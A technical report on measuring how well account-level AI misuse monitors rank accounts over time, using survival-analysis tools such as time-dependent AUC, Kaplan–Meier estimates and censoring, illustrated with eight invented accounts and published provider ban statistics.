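# Time-dependent discrimination measures for misuse-risk scores that are updated as account activity accumulates

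## How accounts are scored, and what survival analysis adds

Time-dependent discrimination measures describe how well a risk score that changes over time separates subjects who later have some event from subjects who do not. They allow for subjects who leave observation before their outcome is known. Medical statisticians use them for patients who return for repeated tests, where the event might be a relapse and some patients move away before anyone learns whether they had one.

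Companies that provide AI models have similar data. They monitor accounts for signs that a user is trying to misuse a model, for instance to write malware or grow a pathogen. They update their assessment of each account as its activity accumulates, and they close some accounts. The medical measures seem to suit this data, but closing an account because of the monitor's output prevents the provider from seeing the later behaviour that would have shown whether the monitor was right. This problem is mostly absent from medicine, where a blood test does not itself end observation of the patient.

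In this report, a risk score is a number that a monitor gives an account, with higher numbers meaning that misuse is more likely (statisticians call it a "marker"). An updated score is one that the monitor recomputes after new activity on the same account. The misuse event is the account's first confirmed serious misuse, under a definition that the evaluator fixes before starting. Removal is the provider's suspension or ban of the account. A provider can remove an account that has had no misuse event, and an account can stay active for months after one.

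### What an account-level monitor does

Providers look at whole accounts as well as single messages because some misuse is visible only across many messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the example of violence, where one message may look harmless while a pattern across conversations looks worrying. The cyberattack threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers users who spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and tools.

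According to OpenAI's community-safety statement, automated systems flag an account or conversation using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and comparison against known material. Trained staff then read the flagged activity in context, including any "patterns of behavior over time". They may dismiss the flag, send it up for closer review or find a violation. If the violation is bannable, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately and may also ban the user's other accounts. Users can appeal.

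Developers who use OpenAI's API face a more gradual process. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if those requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. Because one organisation may serve many people, OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a stable code for the individual end user, hashed so that it carries no personal information. It lets OpenAI block one user without blocking the others. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier completely, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one.

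OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, describes a softer response to suspected hacking. OpenAI temporarily suspends access for the whole organisation if it sends no user identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI temporarily suspends only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

The Astra card describes what happens between a flag and a ban. Accounts that reach defined biological, chemical or cybersecurity thresholds may go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, manual review. OpenAI may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, withdraw some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Such decisions take severity and repeat violations into account, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). These descriptions don't specify the form of the underlying score, and OpenAI refers to "a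 variety of signals", so there may be no single number. But a threshold on overall risk implies at least an ordering of accounts, which is all a discrimination measure needs.

Anthropic similarly investigates patterns of violations and may act against the account as a whole. For API customers, it ties warnings to running thresholds of violations across the entire API account. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Bans are a rather noisy proxy for misuse, because these totals include bans for other reasons, such as sign-ups from unsupported locations, and some bans are overturned. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

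OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the company assesses an account as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitoring systems take in more context. A high score therefore changes what the account can do next and how much of its activity the systems monitor, well before any ban.

### Eight accounts

All calculations from here on use the same eight invented accounts. A monitor scores each one from 0 to 100 on day 0, when observation starts, and again on days 10 and 20 if the account is still open and free of misuse. Observation stops on day 30.

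| Account | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | – | Misuse on day 15 |
| B | 60 | – | – | Misuse on day 6 |
| C | 20 | 35 | 80 | Misuse on day 25 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 30 | Event-free at day 30 |
| E | 40 | 60 | – | User closed it on day 12 |
| F | 10 | 15 | 10 | Event-free at day 30 |
| G | 25 | 20 | 85 | Event-free at day 30 |
| H | 35 | 30 | – | User closed it on day 18 |

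The scores for accounts C and G both stay low until day 20 and then jump, but only C's jump comes before any misuse.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC

Suppose for now that the provider bans only A, B and C, each when it confirms their misuse. A hasty evaluator would label the accounts by whether they were ever banned, take each account's latest score, and check whether the banned accounts scored higher. A, B and C are then the cases (accounts that have the event, under the definition in use), and the other five are the controls.

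To act on scores, a monitor needs a threshold. If it flags every account whose latest score is 60 or more, it flags all three cases. Its sensitivity, the share of cases that it flags, is 3/3; machine-learning papers usually write "recall" for the same quantity. It also flags E and G, and leaves D, F and H alone, so its specificity, the share of controls that it leaves unflagged, is 3/5. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate, here 2/5. Moving the threshold trades one quantity against the other:

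| Flag accounts scoring at least | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0/3 | 4/5 |
| 80 | 1/3 | 4/5 |
| 70 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 60 | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| 30 | 3/3 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 3/3 | 0/5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random control, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

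With three cases and five controls, there are 15 pairs to compare. The case has the higher score in 11 of them, and in one pair B and E tie at 60. In the other three pairs the control is G, whose latest score of 85 is higher than that of any case. The tie counts as half, so the AUC is (11 + 0.5) / 15, or about 0.77.

### What the single figure leaves out

That 0.77 mixes scores from different days. The calculation counts A against G as an error because A's 70 is less than G's 85, but the monitor gave G its 85 on day 20, five days after A's misuse. On day 10, when both accounts were open and neither had misused anything, A scored 70 and G scored 20, so the monitor ranked them correctly. The comparison of B with G has the same flaw, since they scored 60 and 25 on the only day when the monitor scored both. Of the three apparent errors, only C against G is real, because the monitor gave them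 their scores of 80 and 85 on the same day.

The mixing can also make a monitor look better than it is. Day 0 is the only day on which all eight accounts have a score, and on that day the case has the higher score in 8 of the 15 pairs, an AUC of 0.53. C scored 20 that day, below four of the five controls. Most of the monitor's apparent performance came from later updates, so a provider that hoped to act in the first week would get much less from it than 0.77 suggests. A worse problem arises in real logs if the monitor keeps scoring an account during or after the misuse. The latest score then reflects the misuse itself, and the AUC measures how well the monitor recognises something that has already happened.

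The length of observation causes a separate problem. If observation ends at day 20, just after the scores update, C counts as a control with a score of 80. Both remaining cases, A and B, score lower than C, so the AUC is 7.5/12, or 0.625. If observation ends ten days later, C counts as a case and the same score of 80 counts in the monitor's favour, even though the monitor did nothing differently.

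Accounts E and H pose the same problem, but waiting would not solve it because their users left. Counting them as controls assumes that neither would have misused the model by day 30. If H had done so, with all scores unchanged, the AUC would have been 0.625. If E had done so instead, it would have been 0.75. Excluding both accounts gives 0.67. The "ever banned" column does not help an evaluator choose among these figures.

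Social-media data suggest that such differences in timing are systematic. Pierri et al. (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, found that Twitter suspended accounts created during major political events significantly earlier than accounts that already existed. An evaluation that followed all accounts for only a short time would therefore overrepresent suspensions of new accounts. Twitter's interface gave no suspension dates, so Pierri et al. used an account's last appearance in the data as a proxy, but a provider evaluating its own monitor should have the actual dates.

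### Event times, hazard and censoring

Survival analysis replaces each account's yes-or-no label with a time and a mark for what ended the observation. *T* is the time of an account's misuse event, and *U* is the time at which observation would otherwise stop. The evaluator sees only the earlier of the two and knows which one it was. The record for account A is day 15 with an event, for account E day 12 without one, and for account D day 30 without one.

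An account is censored if observation ends before a misuse event has been seen, so the time of the event, if any, remains unknown. D, F and G are censored at day 30 because the study ends, and E and H are censored earlier because their users closed them. A censored record still carries information. For example, E had no misuse event in the first 12 days. An account is at risk at a given time if it is still under observation and has not yet had a misuse event.

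Two functions describe the event times. The survival function, *S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*), is the probability that an account gets past time *t* without misuse. The hazard is the rate at which misuse occurs at time *t* among the accounts that have got that far:

*h*(*t*) = lim P(*t* ≤ *T* < *t* + Δ | *T* ≥ *t*) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero.

The hazard is useful here because the condition after the bar restricts the comparison at each moment to accounts that could still have the event. The hazard and the survival function determine each other through *S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*), so survival falls quickly where the hazard is high. *T* can be the time of any event, not just death or something bad. *Survival analysis for user disengagement prediction* (2022) applies this framework to people who disengage from question-and-answer websites.

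The standard way to estimate *S*(*t*) from censored records is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each day *tᵢ* on which at least one event occurs, count the events *dᵢ* and the accounts at risk just before them, *nᵢ*. The fraction *dᵢ*/*nᵢ* estimates the chance of an event on that day for an account that has reached it. Then multiply together the chances of getting through each event day:

*Ŝ*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*), over all event days *tᵢ* ≤ *t*.

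For the eight accounts the work takes three steps.

| Event day | At risk | Events | Chance of getting through | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 1 (B) | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 15 | 6 | 1 (A) | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 (C) | 3/4 | 0.547 |

E is in the denominator on day 6 but not on day 15. H is in it on days 6 and 15 but not on day 25. The estimated probability of misuse by day 30 is 1 − 0.547, or about 45%. Counting 3 events among 8 accounts would have given 37.5%, which treats E and H as if they had been observed to the end without misuse. Leaving E and H out would have given 3 in 6, or 50%, which discards the combined 30 days of clean behaviour observed in those two accounts.

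The estimator assumes that accounts that leave would have had the same later risk as those that stay. Users who close an account because they have finished a project or found a cheaper service may well satisfy this assumption. But even this small example gives some reason to doubt it, since E had a score of 60 when its user closed it, higher than any other open account except A. A provider that removes accounts because of their scores violates the assumption unless the analysis takes the scores into account.

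*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) applies survival analysis to accounts by estimating Kaplan–Meier curves for users of a social platform, with lasting inactivity as the event. Such a curve describes how fast a population of accounts has its events, but it uses no risk scores, so it cannot show whether a monitor picked out the right accounts. Measuring that requires combining the ranking idea behind the AUC with a record of which accounts were at risk at each time. A time-dependent AUC does this by defining cases and controls at a stated time. A concordance index does it over the whole follow-up, as the share of comparable pairs in which the account with the earlier event had the higher score.

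### What providers and evaluators have published

Searches up to early December 2026 found no time-dependent AUC or concordance index for an account-level misuse monitor. The searches were four arXiv queries (account-level misuse monitoring, detection of malicious users of language models, time-dependent AUC or concordance for misuse, and time to account suspension) and web searches for OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards. They did not cover the contents of Anthropic's cards, or Google and other providers. A company could also easily compute such figures and keep them private.

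OpenAI does publish results for examples of content. In its system card for GPT-5.6, it reported that its monitoring system had an overall recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, on a test set that combined difficult cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. The Astra card describes the same kind of test. Neither test tracks accounts over time, and results for single items do not convert easily into results for accounts. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, and its errors were independent, an innocent user with 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Errors are surely not independent, which is one reason to measure accounts directly.

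Academic evaluations also mostly stop at the conversation level. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, and reports recall at fixed false-positive rates for passages and whole conversations. It also reports a partial AUC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates up to 10%, where a provider could realistically operate.

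Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) come closest to a timed evaluation in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and marked a "harm window" in each harmful one, running from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one transcript, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would be too early to justify, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to help.

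On attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, the monitors that judged the agent's actions reached a standard AUC of 0.95, but every monitor in the study timed its first flag poorly. This is good evidence that a monitor can have a high AUC and still flag at the wrong time, at least within a conversation. The benchmark doesn't show how well monitors work on accounts, because every transcript is complete and labeled, and none is cut short by an account closure.

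*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses a concordance index to measure how well statistical models rank conversations by how soon a chatbot starts to contradict itself under pressure. The method is the right one, but the unit is again a conversation, and the event is the chatbot contradicting itself rather than a user misusing it.

Retail customers are a closer match for AI accounts, because they are observed for months and leave at different times. *Modelling customer churn for the retail industry* (2023) discusses both the concordance index and a time-dependent AUC for predicting which customers will leave. It warns that the AUC may be biased where some customers never leave, since most survival methods assume that everyone eventually has the event. This would be a serious problem for AI accounts, most of which never have a misuse event, but the warning seems overstated for an AUC with a fixed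 horizon, because an account that never misuses the model is a control at every horizon. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024), a tutorial, raises a more practical concern. It covers time-dependent AUCs that correct for censoring by estimating how likely subjects were to remain under observation, and it cautions that the AUC can be unreliable if that estimate is poor. For an AI provider, the estimate would have to include the chance that the provider's own monitor had the account removed.

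## Turning account logs into event-time data

A provider's logs contain messages, scores, flags, reviewers' decisions and closures, but not event times. The eight accounts in the example all started on day 0, and each had at most one misuse date and a clear last day. With real logs, the evaluator has to choose all of these. Each choice changes which accounts are at risk when a misuse event occurs, and so which scores the measure compares.

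### Accounts, people and organisations

The account is the easiest unit to use, because the monitor scores accounts and the provider can close them. But people who lose one account can open another. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account for breaking its usage policy, after an automated system detected it and human reviewers examined it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, told the Canadian government that the same person had used a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the person was publicly named as the Tumbler Ridge school shooter. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) dates the attack to February 10, 2026, about eight months after the ban. An account-level dataset from January 2026 would have recorded the first account as a confirmed case and the second as an unrelated, ordinary account.

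Suppose one person holds both B and G. If we count people instead of accounts, there are seven subjects, and this person's misuse event is B's, on day 6. G then drops out of every later comparison, so the number at risk is five instead of six on day 15 and three instead of four on day 25. The estimated probability of misuse by day 30 rises from 45% to 54%. The monitor's one real ranking error, G's 85 against C's 80, also disappears, because the 85 is no longer a false alarm but a high score for someone who had already misused the model.

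An evaluator who counts people needs a way to link each person's accounts and a rule for combining their scores. The highest score across a person's accounts is a sensible default. Linking can introduce bias if investigators look for linked accounts only after a ban, because they then merge the accounts of misusers and leave those of honest users separate. The evaluator should apply the same linking rule to everyone, using only information that was available at the time.

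A different problem is that a large network of accounts can dominate the AUC if each account counts as a separate case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread their traffic over "sprawling networks of fraudulent accounts", through which AI companies collect Claude's answers to train their own models. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Suppose a monitor recognises 20,000 accounts in that network perfectly but does no better than chance on 1,000 other misusing accounts. Its AUC over all 21,000 cases would be (20,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.5) / 21,000, or about 0.98. Counting the network as one case would lower it to about 0.50.

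Organisations have the opposite problem, because many people share one record. If each user has a 0.1% chance of a misuse event during the study, and users act independently, an organisation with 500 users has a 39% chance of at least one. A monitor could therefore rank organisations fairly well by size alone. The safety identifiers that developers send to OpenAI allow a finer unit of analysis, but their stability depends on the developer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID for people who are not logged in, so the same person may return as a new subject with no history. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells developers to stop blocked users from opening a new account, which OpenAI can't easily do itself.

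The unit of analysis should usually be whatever the provider scores and blocks, and the evaluator should keep linked accounts together when calculating uncertainty. Where the links are reliable, a second analysis by person is worthwhile.

### Time zero and late entry

Time zero is the moment from which the evaluator counts each subject's time. The example used the day the monitor started, which is the same calendar date for every account. The evaluator could instead use the day the user opened the account, so that time measures the account's age.

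There is evidence that risk depends on both account age and calendar date. In the data of Pierri et al., Twitter suspended new accounts earlier than old ones, which suggests comparing accounts of the same age. But Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, the company redirected nearly half the campaign's traffic to that model within 24 hours. Accounts of the same age may therefore have very different opportunities for misuse before and after a release.

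An age clock introduces late entry, also called left truncation. An account that was 40 days old when monitoring started provides no data on monitored risk at age 10, and it is in the data only because nobody had closed it before monitoring started. Suppose the eight accounts had the following ages on day 0.

| Account | Age on day 0 | Age when observation ended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | Misuse |
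| B | 0 | 6 | Misuse |
| E | 0 | 12 | Closed by user |
| H | 5 | 23 | Closed by user |
| G | 10 | 40 | Event-free |
| C | 40 | 65 | Misuse |
| D | 50 | 80 | Event-free |
| F | 200 | 230 | Event-free |

An account is at risk at a given age only if observation of it began before that age and had not yet ended. At age 6, when B misuses the model, only A, B, E and H are at risk. At age 15 only A, G and H are, and at age 65 only C and D. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival to age 65 is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.25. Ignoring late entry and counting every account from age 0 would give 8, 6 and 3 accounts at risk, and an estimate of 0.49. The higher estimate includes weeks that C, D and F had to complete without misuse to enter the data.

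The same rule determines which scores to compare. When A misuses the model, A's score is compared with those of five other accounts if time is counted from day 0, but only with those of G and H if time is measured by account age. The correction also assumes that accounts which entered late have the same risk at a given age as accounts observed from the start. If the provider purged suspicious accounts just before it turned the monitor on, the older accounts left in the data would have unusually low risk for their age.

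Setting time zero at an account's first flag is wrong for this purpose, because the data would then exclude every account the monitor never flagged, including the misusers it missed.

### Days or messages

The clock could count messages instead of days, so that it advances only when somebody uses the account. This has some appeal, since no misuse can occur while an account is idle.

Suppose C's user sends two messages a day and G's user sends one. C's misuse on day 25 then occurs at its 50th message, while G has only 30 messages when the study ends. If time is measured in days, G is still at risk when C misuses the model, and the pair counts as an error because G's score of 85 is higher than C's 80. If time is measured in messages, G's observation ends 20 messages before C's misuse, so the pair can't be compared and is no longer counted as an error, although neither score has changed.

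Days are a better default time scale than message counts for account monitoring. Reviewers plan their work in days, and a warning that comes 40 messages ahead could give a provider a month or ten minutes to act. A second analysis that measures time in messages is still useful, because a score that adds up suspicious signals may rise just because an account is more active.

### Four dates for one misuse event

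A single incident can leave four dates in the logs:

- misuse, when the account did the prohibited thing;
- detection, when the monitor or a person first noticed it;
- confirmation, when a reviewer decided that it was serious misuse;
- removal, when the provider closed the account.

They needn't come in this order, since a provider may suspend an account before the review ends. They can also differ between accounts for reasons unrelated to the users. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored operation in mid-September 2025, then investigated it for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. An evaluator who used ban dates as event dates would record some of those accounts as misusing Claude days later than others just because investigators reached them later.

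The event time should be the misuse date. Suppose account A's misuse on day 15 was detected on day 17 and confirmed on day 22, and the account was removed on day 23. If the evaluator uses the removal date, A still counts as at risk when the monitor updates its scores on day 20. The monitor's data include the misuse by then, so it might give A a score of 95, higher than every control's.

Using the misuse date as the event time means waiting for reviewers to confirm the misuse. If they confirm C's misuse of day 25 only on day 32, logs copied on day 30 show C as an event-free account with a score of 80. The evaluator can still end observation on day 30, but shouldn't finalize the labels until most reviews of that period are complete.

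The definition of a misuse event also has to specify what counts as serious. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity a risk score from 0 to 100. They placed 33% of the accounts at medium risk or above in the first half of the year they studied, and 56% in the second half. If the misuse event were defined as "medium risk or above", the share of these accounts counted as cases would have risen by about 70% between the two halves. They also discuss an inexperienced user who produces a working exploit by accident, with no bad intent. Their score is designed to register such an account, but a definition of misuse that requires intent would exclude it.

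### Misuse that a provider finds only at a review

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know the misuse date *T*, only that it fell between a clean review on date *L* and a later review on date *R*, so that *L* < *T* ≤ *R*. This is called interval censoring.

If reviewers examined the eight accounts on days 10, 20 and 30, they would know only that A's misuse happened after day 10 and no later than day 20. Dating it to the day 20 review is simple, but it would rank A's score of 70 below G's, which jumped to 85 that day. On day 15, when the misuse actually happened, A's 70 was well above G's 20. Accounts that close between reviews also leave a gap. E passed its review on day 10 and its user closed it on day 12, so nobody checked the last two days and, strictly, E's clean record ends on day 10.

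Rueten-Budde, Spreafico and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of gap can distort an AUC in *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data*. In an illness-death model, a patient starts out healthy, may become ill, and may die from either state. They used the illness as a binary risk score (present or absent) and death as the event. They simulated each scenario 1,000 times, with the illness detectable only at visits 3, 6 or 12 months apart, and estimated the AUC with a standard Cox regression that treated the date of diagnosis as the date of onset.

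One version of the AUC compared patients dying at a given moment with those who survived it, using their illness status at that moment. Its true value at year 1 was 0.71. Ignoring the gaps between visits lowered the estimate by 0.04 when visits were every 3 months, 0.07 when they were every 6 months and 0.21 when they were yearly. With yearly visits the estimate was 0.50, no better than chance, because no patient had been diagnosed before the first visit. By year 5 the errors had shrunk to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. Simulating 2,000 patients instead of 1,000 made almost no difference to the average estimates, so a larger dataset would not have corrected these errors.

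The other version started from each patient's illness status at a visit and counted deaths over the next five years. The same regression then had almost no bias, however far apart the visits were. This makes sense, since the status was current at the visit and the simulation recorded deaths exactly.

Models that allow for the gaps helped only if their mathematical form matched the data. A model with the same form as the simulated data was nearly unbiased. With yearly visits, a more rigid model's estimate was still 0.09 too low at year 1, and a flexible model failed to produce an estimate in more than half of the runs in one scenario. On real records of 2,232 sarcoma patients, estimates of the year-1 AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.81 depending on the method.

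The sizes of these errors don't carry over to misuse monitors. The simulation had exact event dates and uncertain dates for the risk scores, whereas a provider normally has exact scores and an uncertain misuse date. Rueten-Budde and colleagues also assumed that the timing of visits did not depend on the patient's health, but a provider reviews an account sooner when its score is high. The contrast between the two versions still suggests reviewing all accounts on the same days and having the prediction windows begin and end on those days. The evaluator then knows which window each event belongs to without knowing its exact date.

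A provider can also date the start of misuse more easily than a hospital can date the start of a tumour's spread, because messages have timestamps. If the logs still exist, a reviewer who confirms misuse can usually scroll back to the first message that qualifies. Interval censoring should then be limited to accounts whose logs have expired and to misuse that emerges gradually, with no single message marking the start.

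### When observation ends

Removal ends observation too, and whether to treat it as censoring or as a competing event depends on the question the evaluator is asking.

Many users stop writing without closing their accounts. Ending their observation at the last message overstates risk, because an account with a misuse event was necessarily active that day, while quiet accounts that should still count as at risk have already left the data. It is better to keep an open account at risk, or to end its observation after a fixed period of silence, such as 30 days, and count those days as observed. The last-appearance proxy of Pierri et al. can similarly come too early for a quiet account. Because it also counts tweets that other people direct at the account, it can come too late for one that people keep mentioning after its suspension.

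Some removed accounts return. *I'll be back* (2021), a study of restored Twitter accounts, notes that they are a small proportion of the total. It found that the emotional tone of their tweets was similar before suspension and after restoration, which is some reason to treat a restored account as the same subject. The evaluator can handle these accounts like late entries, by taking each one out of the risk set while it is closed and putting it back when it reopens.

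All of this fits into one table with a row for each period when an account was open and its score didn't change. Here, D's record includes a hypothetical suspension, made by mistake, from day 12 to day 17.

| Account | From day | To day | Score | Misuse at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 30 | No |
| A | 10 | 15 | 70 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 10 | 50 | No |
| D | 10 | 12 | 40 | No |
| D | 17 | 20 | 40 | No |
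| D | 20 | 30 | 30 | No |

D has no row covering day 15, so it is not a control when A misuses the model. Standard survival software accepts data in this form.

### Why a ban is a poor stand-in for misuse

Confirming when misuse occurred takes work, but every provider already has a list of bans. Anthropic's published totals give an idea of how loosely bans correspond to confirmed misuse. The totals come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) pages, and from the January 2026 and July 2026 editions of the second page.

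| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Policies that the page names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |

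The wider list of policies makes the later totals hard to compare with the earlier ones. But the same policies applied in both of the last two periods, so they don't explain why bans rose almost eightfold between them. Serious misuse seems unlikely to have risen that much in six months. Mass closures of fraudulent accounts could produce a jump like this, but Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason. An evaluator who used bans as events would see a large rise in the hazard and couldn't tell whether more misuse had caused it.

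We can't tell from appeals how many bans were mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned a number of bans equal to 10.6% of the appeals it received, up from about 3% in each of the two previous periods. But users filed only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may give up and go elsewhere. Some bans aren't caused by anything the user did. On OpenAI's forum, a support reply to rvarella in *Account Deactivated* said that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts.

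An account may be banned for a real violation that is not the one the score is meant to predict. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined Twitter accounts that had posted tweets annotated by the researchers. The suspended accounts tended to be new, with low reputations, and they posted more flagged content elsewhere, so suspension partly reflected behaviour other than the tweet under study. Likewise, a monitor for biological misuse might score well against all bans because it recognises spammers.

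Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts with better labels. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, and each came with a summary of what the user did. But the researchers picked this subset because enough detail was available, and it includes no controls. The risk scores also describe misuse that had already happened, so they can't be used to test prediction.

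Ban records also omit misuse that the monitor fails to detect. Suppose half of all misusing accounts score higher than every honest account, and the other half are indistinguishable from honest ones. The true AUC is 0.75. If reviewers look only at high scorers, they confirm and ban the first half, while the second half stays in the data as controls, and the measured AUC is close to 1. Correcting this requires reviewing some accounts regardless of their scores.

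### SAFE, a model that treats suspension as the event

Fraud researchers dealt with several of these problems years ago. *SAFE* (Zheng, Yuan and Wu, 2019) presents its model as the first use of survival analysis for fraud detection. The model treats suspension by the platform as the event and is meant to flag users before it happens.

SAFE is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. At each observation *k* it outputs a positive hazard λ*ₖ*. The survival probability after *t* observations is *S*(*t*) = exp(−(λ₁ + … + λ*ₜ*)), and the model flags the user once this falls below a threshold. Because *S* can only fall, a flag is permanent. The researchers wanted permanent flags because an ordinary classifier may change a user's label from fraudster to normal and back again across consecutive observations.

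The training data recorded when a platform suspended each user, but not when the fraud took place. A standard survival model is trained to place the event exactly at the recorded time, so it learns to keep the hazard low until the suspension. Zheng and colleagues changed one term for suspended users, replacing the probability that the event happens *at* time *t* with the probability that it happens *before* *t*. If Λ is the sum of a user's hazards, the loss for a suspended user becomes −ln(1 − exp(−Λ)), which falls as any of the hazards rises, including the earliest. The loss for an active user is still Λ, so minimizing it lowers all the hazards.

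This loss deals with late labels by depending only on the total, so it doesn't penalise early warnings, but it doesn't give them any extra reward either. *S*(*t*) also no longer estimates the chance that a user remains unsuspended at *t*, though it is still usable as a risk score. After five observations, SAFE reached an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the same network trained with the ordinary loss.

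The main test used 51,608 randomly collected Twitter users, whom the researchers checked every three days from August 13 to October 13, 2017, for 21 observations. They recorded changes in five counts, such as followers and tweets. Twitter suspended 7,790 of the users during that time. SAFE's accuracy rose from 0.65 after one observation to 0.75 after five. Over the whole period, SAFE flagged 82% of fraudsters before their suspension, while a comparable neural network trained as a classifier flagged 24%. SAFE flagged them an average of 11.1 observations, or about 33 days, before suspension, compared with 9.6 observations for the classifier. A second test, on 1,759 Wikipedia editors, measured time in edits instead of days, and SAFE's average accuracy over the first five edits was 0.76.

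These are accuracies after a fixed number of observations, not time-dependent AUCs. They are also hard to apply to a live monitor because of two choices made in building the Twitter data.

The researchers kept only suspended users with at least 12 observations. This removed 5,020 of the 7,790, nearly two thirds, all of them the users Twitter had suspended fastest. The filter also selects on the future, because at the first observation no one can know which accounts will last until the twelfth. It guaranteed that any correct flag within the first five observations would be about three weeks early. A time-dependent AUC would have kept the quickly suspended users and counted them as cases in the first weeks.

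They then balanced the classes, with 2,770 suspended users and 2,770 active ones. On average, balancing doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, and therefore doesn't change the AUC, but it does change accuracy and precision (the share of flags that are correct). After five observations, SAFE had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.66, which imply that it flagged about 16% of active users. At that rate, it would flag roughly 6,800 of all 43,818 active users incorrectly and 1,800 suspended users correctly, a precision of about 21%. Accuracy would also be misleading for the full set of users, since a monitor that flagged nobody would classify about 94% of them correctly.

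The 82% needs similar caution because Zheng and colleagues don't report how many active users SAFE had flagged by the end of the period. Flags are permanent, so that number can only have grown after the fifth observation.

Later survival models of account suspension are hard to find. *Russo-Ukrainian War* (2023) predicts Twitter suspensions from a fixed 21-day window of activity and tests the model on a second, later 21-day period. This is better than testing on a random split, but the fixed window again reduces the outcome to a yes-or-no label.

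### Accounts that will never misuse anything

SAFE's definition of censoring includes an assumption that is false for most accounts. Zheng and colleagues write that when a user's event falls outside the observation window, "we know it will occur later". Nobody knows whether an unsuspended Twitter user will be suspended later, and for AI accounts the assumption would mean that every customer eventually misuses the model.

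Survival analysis doesn't need the assumption. An account that will never misuse the model can simply have *T* = ∞, and censoring at day 30 then means only that *T* > 30. If a share π of accounts will never have the event, the survival function for the whole population is

*S*(*t*) = π + (1 − π) *S*₁(*t*),

where *S*₁ is the survival function of the accounts that will. The curve levels off at π instead of falling to zero. Statisticians call this a cure model, after patients whom treatment has cured for good.

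For the eight accounts, the estimated curve stays at 0.547 from day 25 to day 30. Five days without an event are too few to tell whether that 55% of accounts will never reach misuse or just haven't reached it yet. Estimating π requires follow-up far beyond the last events. An AUC at a fixed horizon doesn't require π, but the average time to misuse is not finite when some accounts never reach it.

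The assumption causes more problems in a monitor like SAFE. Its hazards are always positive, so an honest account's survival probability keeps falling while the account stays open. With a hazard of just 0.01 per observation and a threshold of 0.5, SAFE would flag the account at its 70th observation, after about seven months of harmless use. Twitter users in the test had only 21 observations, too few for this problem to appear.

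*Evolve Path Tracer* (2023), a later system for detecting malicious cryptocurrency addresses early, drops the requirement that the survival probability never rise, for a related reason. Its predictions in the first hours are often wrong, and a probability that could only fall would prevent it from correcting some of those errors. It therefore allows negative hazards, so the probability can rise again. The result is no longer strictly a survival probability, but discrimination can still be measured because it depends only on the order of the scores.

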